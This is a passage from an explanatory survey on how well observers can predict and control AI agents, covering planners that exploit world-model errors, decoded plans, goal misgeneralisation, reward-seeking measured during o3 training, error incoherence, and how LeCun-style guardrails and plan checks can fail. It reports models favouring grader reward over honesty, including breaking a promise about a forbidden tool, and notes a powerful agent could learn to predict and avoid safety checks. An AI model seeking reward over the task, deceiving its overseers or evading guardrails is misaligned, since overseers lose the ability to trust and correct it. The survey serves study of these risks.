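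An observer who knows the rules might not think of a plan that relies on something impossible. Zhao and colleagues added a second network that estimates how many moves the agent needs to reach a target, and rejects targets the agent will probably never reach. The network can't learn this from the agent's successes alone, since the agent has never reached an impossible state. So only half of the targets in its training examples came from the same attempt, while a quarter came from other attempts at the same task and a quarter were imagined by the agent. Agents with this check made fewer impossible plans and did better on unfamiliar grids.

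### What the remedies do to predictability

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall, with the agent carrying out one plan from start to finish.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Penalise plans that fail a "round-trip" check | 76% |
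| Correct the training data | 82% |

The method in the fourth row uses an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of training data, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty, and the planner adds it to the cost. Suppose the robot in the earlier example, with 100 unfamiliar plans and one familiar road, adds a penalty of 2 to each unfamiliar plan. It then takes the familiar road 99.7% of the time instead of 10%.

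An uncertainty penalty can make an agent easier to predict because it keeps the agent close to what it has done before. But the observer must also know about this penalty, which is a cost that isn't part of the task specification. Exploration has the opposite effect, since an exploring agent may seek out the places that a cautious one avoids. A cautious agent may also never take the actions that would correct its model. An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all of its models share, which is a danger when they learn from the same faulty data.

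The round-trip check uses a small network to estimate which actions would have produced the predicted states. If the estimated actions don't match the planned ones, the plan's cost goes up. On Wall, the check reduced the share of solved problems that the planner later lost from 52% to 10%. It did not significantly help the six planners that rarely exploited their models.

Another approach is to search only near actions that are known to work. *Back on Track* (2026) centres the search on the actions of an existing policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. An observer who has that policy can use it as a first guess at what the agent will do. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues went further and ignored the world model. Their agent averaged the actions from the 30 most relevant demonstrations, and solved 127 of 168 new tasks. When it used the model to choose among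 the same demonstrations, it solved at most 87. Anyone with the demonstrations could predict the averaged actions exactly. But averaging solved only 3 of 64 Wall problems, because the demonstrations went through the door at different times.

The most common remedy is to plan a short distance ahead and replan after the first action or two, so that errors have less time to build up. With d = 1%, the model and the world agree on at least 95% of the probability after 5 steps, but the guarantee falls to 61% after 50. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains larger V-JEPA-style models, carries out only the first action of each plan. Replanning makes the outcome easier to predict, since the agent can recover from a bad plan, but it makes the written plan a worse guide to later actions. The agent will discard most of that plan, and the next one depends on an image that nobody has seen yet.

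Short plans also have a limit that better models can't remove. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners that looked five steps ahead on sixteen simulated tasks. Even when they replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors, success fell from 92% with the target five steps away to 41% with it twenty steps away. The planner measures how close each plan gets to the target, so it undervalues necessary detours, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping.

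For distant goals, carrying out a single imagined plan succeeded 23% of the time, and replanning raised this to 30%. Looking as far ahead as the goal gave 47%, and sub-goals from an expert, each five steps ahead, gave 76%. Sub-goals also help an observer. In the pick-and-place tests, the V-JEPA 2 arm worked towards three pictures in turn: the object in its grip for 4 steps, the object near its destination for the next 10, and the object in place for the last 4. Someone with the pictures and this timetable would know the arm's goal at every step, even if they couldn't predict its movements.

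## What trained agents reveal about their plans and objectives

An observer could follow the V-JEPA 2 arm's goals because people had supplied the pictures it worked towards. Most trained agents aren't given such a list of goals, but an observer who can inspect what an agent computes before each move may find its next moves there. The observer may also learn whether the agent is pursuing the objective its designers used in training, which matters for any prediction beyond the next few moves.

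### Reading a plan and running a copy

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) is motivated by cases like a self-driving car about to run a red light, where an early warning would let someone intervene. The test used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. A level can also have several solutions, which makes the moves harder to predict.

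Chung and colleagues trained four agents with different algorithms. MuZero and Thinker are explicit planners, which learn a world model and search in it before each move. DRC has no world model and no search procedure, but it behaves as if it planned, so the researchers call it an implicit planner. IMPALA has no planner and doesn't behave as if it had one.

Each agent had its own predictor, a separate neural network trained on records of the agent's play. In one task, the predictor forecast the agent's next five moves from the current position and the agent's current move. In a second task, it forecast whether the agent would step on a particular blue tile within five steps. The predictor then also received some of the agent's internal computations, and was tested on new levels.

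| Agent | What the predictor could also see | Gain in predicting moves | Gain in predicting the blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The simulated continuation its search visited most | Large | Large |
| Thinker | All its simulated continuations | Large | Large |
| DRC | The network's hidden state | Moderate | None |
| IMPALA | The last convolutional layer | Minimal | None |

Access to the plans of MuZero and Thinker made their moves much easier to predict. The predictions were still uncertain because both agents replan before every move.

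In the other method, simulation, Chung and colleagues trained a world model of the game, ran a copy of the agent in it, and gave the predictor the results. They compare this to putting an animal in an artificial world and watching what it does, and they compare reading an agent's internal computations to recording an animal's brain activity. Simulation worked very well for DRC and IMPALA. With an accurate world model, it gave better forecasts than the predictor could make from the plans of MuZero and Thinker.

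But a simulated agent responds to a simulated board, so if the world model puts a box one square off, the simulated agent may take a route that the real agent would never take. Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller world model, with randomness in the game, and with part of the position hidden. Under these conditions, move forecasts based on simulation lost more accuracy than those based on explicit plans. Their explanation is that an explicit planner has learned to act despite the flaws in its world model, whereas DRC and IMPALA never had to rely on a world model.

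The results for the blue tile were more mixed. Chung and colleagues think the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help because the tile made no difference to those agents, so they had no reason to represent it. A plan made of predicted positions is more useful here because an observer can check it for things the agent ignores, such as a flower bed that isn't in the robot's cost function. These results come from one game and four algorithms, so the ranking of the agents may not hold elsewhere.

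### Planning that nobody programmed

A network can appear to plan without doing so, for instance by applying many learned rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent to find out whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. This definition doesn't require a separate world model.

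DRC processes the 8-by-8 board in three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square, and updates these numbers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained simple probes on the numbers for one square at a time. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle, and similar probes given the board instead of the network's activity did far worse.

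The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw several paths grow at once between updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the extra computation made the decoded plan predict the agent's later actions more accurately.

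A decoded plan could still have no effect on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. In 200 the agent walked the route to reach the boxes, and in the other 200 it pushed a box along it. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the network's activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for the direction the agent would need to take. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

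| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box goes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so merely disturbing the network can make the agent leave the short route. But the probes' patterns worked much more often, which is good evidence that the agent uses the plan the probes decode.

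*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a neural network trained to play Sokoban plans its moves. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. These connections extend a path one square at a time. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path take over. The network learned something like a world model and a search procedure, although nobody gave it either.

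DRC has a readable plan, yet its hidden state helped Chung and colleagues' predictor only moderately. One possible reason is that the arrows show where each box will go but not always which box the agent will push first. An observer needs to know the order to forecast the next five moves, but not to predict how the level will end.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

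### Language models in a grid

Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map from GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, as it crossed a grid. They also compared its moves with those of an optimal policy. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Every move was optimal on grids with no inner walls, but only 67% were optimal in mazes. Its choices also varied more from run to run on the harder grids.

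These figures overstate how well an observer could predict moves on open grids. If the goal is below and to the right, moving down and moving right are often equally good, and Arghal and colleagues counted either as correct. In a maze there is usually one best move, so an observer who predicted it would be wrong about a third of the time.

Some of the model's mistakes had a pattern that the task doesn't explain. Arghal and colleagues put a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In other grids, where two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. An observer who knew only that the cost was the number of steps would have had no reason to expect one path over the other. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from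 its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

To read a model's plan, researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity at one moment. The decoder output all ten moves at once so that it couldn't use its early guesses to work out later ones. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activity from the end of the reasoning. The earlier activity was more informative about longer sequences, but the decoder still got the first five moves all correct in only 7.3% of cases.

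Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, so the activity contains information about later moves. But a decoder given only the rough direction of the goal would also do much better than random guessing. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a plan than Bush and colleagues have for DRC.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on a 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter.

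In a typical decision, the model's favourite move stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. In 753 decisions the model explicitly settled on a move in its written reasoning, and in all but one of them the favourite had stopped changing before that point, typically about 500 tokens earlier. So an observer who can interrupt the model may learn its move well before someone who only reads the text. But they can't be sure of it, because the favourite changed six times on average before it settled, and an observer can't tell at the time whether a change is the last.

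The text still strongly affects the move. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with part of its reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move from that other decision a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move only 13% to 17%. They also added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when its original move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even when the probability was 95% or more.

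Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activity in one layer over the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 21% of cases at best. Other edits might work better, but for now an observer has less reason to trust a plan decoded from this model than one decoded from DRC.

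Okcu and colleagues also tried to infer the model's goal. They fitted a Boltzmann model in which each move depends on the value of the square it leads to. The fitted values predicted 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% when it had to choose before reasoning. Random guessing among the four possible moves would get 25% right. The same method predicted an optimal planner's moves substantially better. An observer would probably have done better by assuming that the model takes a shortest route, since its preferred move was on a shortest route in 77% of the interruptions.

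Even an observer who knows the agent's goal and its beliefs about the grid can mispredict its next move. In three of the failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model had chosen to move in a direction that it correctly said was blocked by a wall. A cost-minimising planner with that information wouldn't waste the step. Okcu and colleagues measured such lapses by comparing the expected value of the model's move with that of the best move given its decoded beliefs. Reasoning reduced this *belief-action gap* from 0.47 to 0.27. The decoded beliefs became less precise, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from knowing the grid better.

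An observer may only need to predict an agent's general behaviour, rather than its exact moves. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used simple probes partway through a model's reasoning to predict how likely the model was to end up behaving in a given way. In every setting tested, the probes did much better than always predicting the average.

### Does training install the objective it used?

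An observer can safely treat the reward function from training, with its sign reversed, as the cost function of an explicit planner if the programmers put that function in the code. This may be wrong for a network trained by reward. Training strengthens whatever computations earned reward, without putting the reward function itself into the network, and those computations may serve a different objective.

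*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the classic example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent ran past it to the end of the level. An observer who relied on the training reward could have predicted that the agent would still dodge the enemies, but would have been wrong about where it was going.

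The failure depends on what the training levels have in common. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

*CoinRun* (2023), a reply named after the game, describes an agent that learned to go for the coin even though the coin was at the end of every rewarded level. But the agent kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had moved.

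Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking assume agents that maximise their reward, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training generally won't produce such agents. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward over doing the task when it can't have both. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, which are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but Turner sees no reason for it to start acting for the sake of the button when it has never done so before.

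Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training levels, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people have other goals. Some learning algorithms have been proved to converge on the reward-maximising policy, but Turner notes that the proofs assume much more exploration than a real agent could survive. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

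Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model, and accepts that an idealised agent called AIXI does maximise reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* largely agrees with Turner but adds that if the people training an agent keep changing their methods until the reward goes up, an observer can expect high reward on the training tasks whatever the agent is aiming for.

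There is now some direct evidence on this question from a large language model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks to give them opposite beliefs about their grader, the process that scores their answers. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse.

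Højmark and colleagues then measured how often each copy wrote list comprehensions. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's, so if the first used them in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Because the two authorities always disagree, the gap shows which one the model follows, and not just that reading about list comprehensions affects how often it writes them.

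They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended on what it believed about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that the task required. The supposed grading rule affected whether the late version kept that promise far more than it had for the early version.

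The method was tested on models whose tendencies were already known. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, which seemed to have learned the cheating less thoroughly, changed much less.

This counts against a strong reading of Turner's claim. In one example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, and a stray note suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. Turner defines a reward optimiser by this choice, but one example doesn't show that the model makes it reliably. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself, which is what Turner's claim is about, from one that uses approval to get something else. Turner also said he hadn't analysed models that learn from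 text before reinforcement learning begins. Such models can already reason about graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning.

To predict a model like this, an observer needs to know what the model believes its grader wants, which may differ from what the grader rewards, and what the model does when it thinks nobody is grading it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against considering only reward-seeking, because several similar motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

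### Systematic and random failures

In the cases so far, an agent that departs from its training objective has been pursuing a different one. An agent might instead fail in a different way each time, in which case an observer wouldn't find a real objective behind its behaviour.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

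| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 m past the door | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 3 m past or 3 m short, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| At the door or 6 m past, equally often | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

The first two robots have the same total error. After a few trips, an observer could predict exactly where the first would stop but could never do better than a coin toss at predicting where the second would.

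Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error was random.

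The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, and the same or slightly more on the hardest.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that minimises a simple cost function step by step. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If this is also true of larger agents, an observer who knows the objective could predict roughly where an agent is heading before being able to predict how it will fall short.

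*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the incoherence measure is a weak indicator of danger because it leaves out the size of the error. A model that nearly always succeeds would count as highly incoherent if its few failures were random. The critique also argues that small networks have a large bias because they lack ability rather than because they have the wrong aim, and that the results can't support conclusions about superintelligent systems.

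In the comments beneath that critique, one of the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. He defended the findings on size because greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of the three main comparisons. But one of those was the experiment with imitation networks, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by their own impressions. The third comparison, which measured real language models, gave mixed results. The result about longer reasoning has much better support.

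Other critics dispute what the measurements mean. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that an explanation unrelated to the models tested would also fit the results.

For an observer, the size of a model's error matters as much as the share of it that is random. If a model answers correctly 99% of the time and its errors are random, an observer who always predicts the correct answer will be right 99% of the time. Some of the measured randomness may also be predictable. On the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues gave the model different worked examples on each attempt, so an observer who saw them might have anticipated some of the changes in its answers.

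Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging nine attempts would reduce the third robot's variance from 9 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 10%. But a robot can't make the same delivery nine times and average the results, and many other actions are just as hard to repeat or undo.

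Averaging also can't correct a wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind. They expect a badly specified objective to account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable.

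## Whether fixed costs and guardrails make an agent controllable

An agent may learn a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. Yann LeCun, a deep learning researcher, wants to avoid this by writing an agent's most important costs into its program, where learning can't change them. He calls this *objective-driven AI*. If it works as he describes, anyone who reads the program will know what the agent is trying to do and some of the things it will never do.

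LeCun described the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). In a February 2026 reply to Yoshua Bengio, who argues for AI that makes predictions without having goals, LeCun said he wants systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them" and that must obey safety guardrails. A blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), quotes the reply. AMI Labs likewise describes agents that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

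### How the design works

The agent is a cost-minimising planner with a learned world model. A module called the *actor* proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each state. The actor revises the sequence until its total cost is low, carries out the first action or two, and replans.

In LeCun's notation, the cost of a state s is

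C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which the designers hard-wire. For a robot, it might include terms for a low battery, dangerous heat or too much force on an arm. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change it, because the agent might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. TC is the *critic*, a network that learns from stored experience to predict later intrinsic costs, including those beyond the last step the planner simulates. Both are weighted sums of simpler terms, for example

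IC(s) = u₁ · IC₁(s) + u₂ · IC₂(s) + …

A module called the *configurator* sets the weights so the agent can focus on different sub-goals at different times. It also adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) separates the task cost, which measures how far the agent will end up from its goal, from *guardrail costs*, which are there for safety. The planner applies the guardrail costs to every state it predicts. If a delivery robot's penalty for being in a flower bed applied only to the final state, the robot could drive across the flowers to the door without penalty.

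LeCun contrasts these agents with language models, which he considers uncontrollable. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't correct one later, which is doubtful for models that check their own work. A planner can score a whole answer before giving it, and its designers can add a guardrail without retraining the planner. LeCun (2024) calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

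The design has one clear advantage for an observer, who doesn't have to check whether training installed the intrinsic cost, because the programmers put it there. Whether that makes the agent controllable depends on how the guardrails enter the calculation and on what the other modules do.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose a robot can reach a customer's door by the path, at a cost of 17, or across the flower bed, at a cost of 7. If a guardrail adds a penalty of 8 for crossing the flowers, that route costs 15 and the robot still takes it. With a penalty of 12, it costs 19 and the robot keeps to the path. But if roadworks then raise the cost of the path to 20, the robot crosses the flowers again.

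A designer could raise the penalty to 1,000, but a planner that minimises expected cost multiplies the penalty by the probability of incurring it. The robot would therefore accept a 0.9% chance of crushing the flowers, an expected cost of 9, to save 10. With a penalty of a million, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of skidding off the path would add 100 to the expected cost, and the robot might never leave the depot. An observer who knows the penalty can rule out only the plans that save too little to offset the expected penalty.

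LeCun seems to want guardrails to be stricter than costs. In the 2023 slides, he writes that guardrail modules "implement constraints", although the planner there minimises them as costs. His February 2026 post also calls the guardrails constraints that the system must obey.

### What a hard constraint depends on

With a hard constraint, the planner discards every plan that it predicts will enter a forbidden state, then picks the lowest-cost plan that remains. If the flower bed is forbidden, the robot won't choose a plan that it predicts will cross it, however much cost that plan would save. This would greatly help an observer, who could rule out such plans without knowing the task or any of its costs.

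But the planner can discard only the plans that are detected as forbidden, and the more forbidden plans it considers, the more likely one is to go undetected. Suppose the flower-bed detector misses 1% of the plans that cross the flowers, independently of one another. If the planner considers 200 such plans, all with a lower cost than taking the path, the detector has an 87% chance of missing at least one. The planner will then choose a plan that crosses the flowers, because it has the lowest cost of those left. LeCun lists preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain as an unsolved problem.

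The agent may also have no record of the flowers. LeCun's world models predict an abstract summary of a scene rather than every detail, and the configurator directs perception towards whatever matters for the current task. Flowers don't matter for delivering a parcel, so the summary may leave them out, and then no guardrail that relies on it can detect them. The way the agent summarises scenes may also change as it learns, while the hard-wired cost stays the same, so a number that used to indicate "wheels on soil" could come to mean something else.

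Almost every plan has some chance of causing harm, so designers have to choose how much risk to allow. If they allow a 1% chance of crossing the flowers on each trip, the chance of at least one crossing in 100 trips is 63%. They also have to decide what the agent should do when every plan breaks a constraint. Stopping is a sensible default for a delivery robot on a pavement, but not for a car on a railway crossing.

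Some of the agent's actions would bypass the guardrails. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes training a second network to imitate the planner's choices. When the agent uses this network, it chooses its action without consulting the world model or the cost module, so the guardrails influence its behaviour only as far as the network has copied the planner correctly. The claim that the agent can only pursue its objectives therefore applies, at best, while it is planning.

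### When the configurator changes the weights

The intrinsic cost terms may be fixed, but the configurator can still change their weights. The robot that saves 10 by crossing the flowers avoids them because the penalty is 12. If the configurator halves the weight on the guardrail, the penalty falls to 6 and the robot crosses.

LeCun recognises part of this problem. He warns that adjusting the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, and suggests that the configurator should change only the weights. But changing one weight is enough to cancel a guardrail. Holding the guardrail's weight constant doesn't solve the problem, because the configurator could double the weight on the task cost. The saving would then count as 20, which is more than 12. Designers would have to limit both weights, or use a hard constraint that the configurator can't alter.

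In the comments on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an online essay about the 2022 paper, readers agreed that such an agent minimises a cost function but disagreed about whether this makes it a utility maximiser. One argued that it might not, because the configurator can change the cost function over time, so the agent's choices may be inconsistent and others could exploit the agent. Another replied that at any moment the agent still calculates expected costs and acts on them.

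Predicting the agent's next action requires knowing its current weights, and predicting its later actions also requires knowing how the configurator will change those weights. If the robot always gives battery use more weight when its charge is low, an observer can treat the charge as part of the state. But if the robot plans with its current weights and doesn't foresee the change, it will be time-inconsistent and may abandon its plan when its battery runs down. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to choose sub-goals.

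### What to hard-wire

Even if an agent has an accurate world model, hard constraints and fixed weights, someone still has to choose its intrinsic cost. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows of a cost that would reliably make a capable agent controllable.

LeCun's suggested costs include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity. Byrnes objects that each of these gives an agent a reason to protect itself and gain control of its surroundings, by the usual argument about instrumental goals. Removing them wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn a good world model, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

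LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Unlike a battery's charge, a person's suffering can't be measured by a sensor. The method that seems most likely to Byrnes is to have people watch videos of the robot with humans and rate how well the humans seem to be doing. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

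He thinks this would fail. The robot could get excellent ratings by keeping people drugged and grateful, or by making videos with odd textures that happen to produce extreme scores. The frozen network would be rating situations unlike any in its training data. The critic would have a similar problem, since it has to estimate the cost of untried plans. The planner could exploit its errors.

Byrnes admits he is guessing at the details, because LeCun describes these drives in only a few phrases. He also doesn't think the problem is unsolvable, since most human brains somehow produce kindness. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode to write, but nobody knows what those lines are.

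LeCun's general answer to the alignment problem is trial and error, with tests in closed-off computing environments (*sandboxes*). He compares designing objectives to making laws, which people already do for "human and superhuman entities". In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared AI safety to aircraft safety, where careful engineering and regulation keep the risk low.

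The comparisons with laws and aircraft are both weaker than they look. Legislators can amend a law when someone finds a loophole, but LeCun wants an intrinsic cost that nobody can modify. Designers could correct that cost in the next version, provided they could still withdraw the current one. Engineers can test an aircraft against the range of weather it will meet, but a planner searches for the conditions where its guardrails fail to add a cost.

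### Inspecting the plan

A flawed cost function does less harm if someone can read the agent's plan and stop the agent in time. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, being able to read the plan is a major advantage of the design. The agent plans explicitly, using a world model that only makes predictions, so people could check the predicted states for catastrophes before the agent acts. Explicit plans made agents easier to predict in the Sokoban experiments.

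A separate check can also catch plans that get past a guardrail inside the planner. Suppose the planner has found a plan that crosses the flowers and that its own detector misses. A second detector that also misses 1% of crossings would catch that plan 99% of the time, as long as the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on a summary that leaves out the flowers, they will both miss the crossing. If the planner responds to each rejection by trying another plan until one passes, the second detector becomes part of the search and loses its advantage.

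The essay acknowledges that people would first have to learn to interpret the world model's internal states. One commenter thought this would be extraordinarily hard, though easier than with other designs. The essay also warns that a powerful agent could learn to predict the safety checks and avoid them.

Another doubt is whether the modules would keep to their roles during training. The world model or the configurator might learn to make some of the decisions itself, and then the visible plan would no longer fully explain the agent's behaviour. LeCun's paper gives some grounds for this concern, because it proposes sending information about how to reduce the cost back through the world model and perception, for learning as well as planning. If training adjusts the world model to reduce the *predicted* cost, optimistic predictions can score better than accurate ones.

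Designers could avoid this by training the world model only on its prediction errors. One commenter on the essay was moderately optimistic that a world model trained this way would remain just a world model. The configurator is harder to isolate because it has to learn how to adjust all the other modules. According to the essay, this probably requires a stage in which the configurator and the other modules adapt to one another.

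### How hard to optimise

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses it to argue that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI.

There are two gaps between what developers want and what they get. First, a trained model never fully meets its training objective, because the network can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best possible network. Second, the objective itself leaves out some of what developers want, because human preferences are too vague and dependent on context to write down completely. Hard-wiring a cost removes the first gap for that cost, but not for the world model or the critic, and it doesn't address the second gap.

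A version of the delivery robot shows how this gap can grow. Suppose the robot's cost is its travel time, and its world model is perfect. Most plans take 5 to 15 minutes, with every time equally likely, and cost the owner only that time. But one plan in 1,000 is a 1-minute shortcut across a flower bed, which costs the owner 50. The robot compares some number of random plans and picks the fastest.

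| Plans compared | Average time, which the robot minimises | Average cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 33.5 |

The robot gets better at minimising its own cost as it compares more plans, but the owner does best when it compares about 14. If one plan in 100,000 were a shortcut, the best number would be about 150. An owner who didn't know about such shortcuts couldn't work out where to stop. A guardrail against crossing flower beds would fix this example, but we can only specify it because we already know about the flowers.

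Maier and colleagues rely on recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on when optimisation becomes harmful. That depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. If they are more common in the goal, optimising the measure keeps helping. As they become more common in the discrepancy, further optimisation first stops helping and can then make things worse, in some cases without limit.

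Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its objectives leave so many things unconstrained. They also say that nobody can check this in advance, since that would require writing down the true goal, so they can't show that the harmful case applies to any particular system. Their mathematical results cover only certain families of probability distributions. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or using networks with less capacity. But nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough if they can't locate the point where optimisation becomes harmful.

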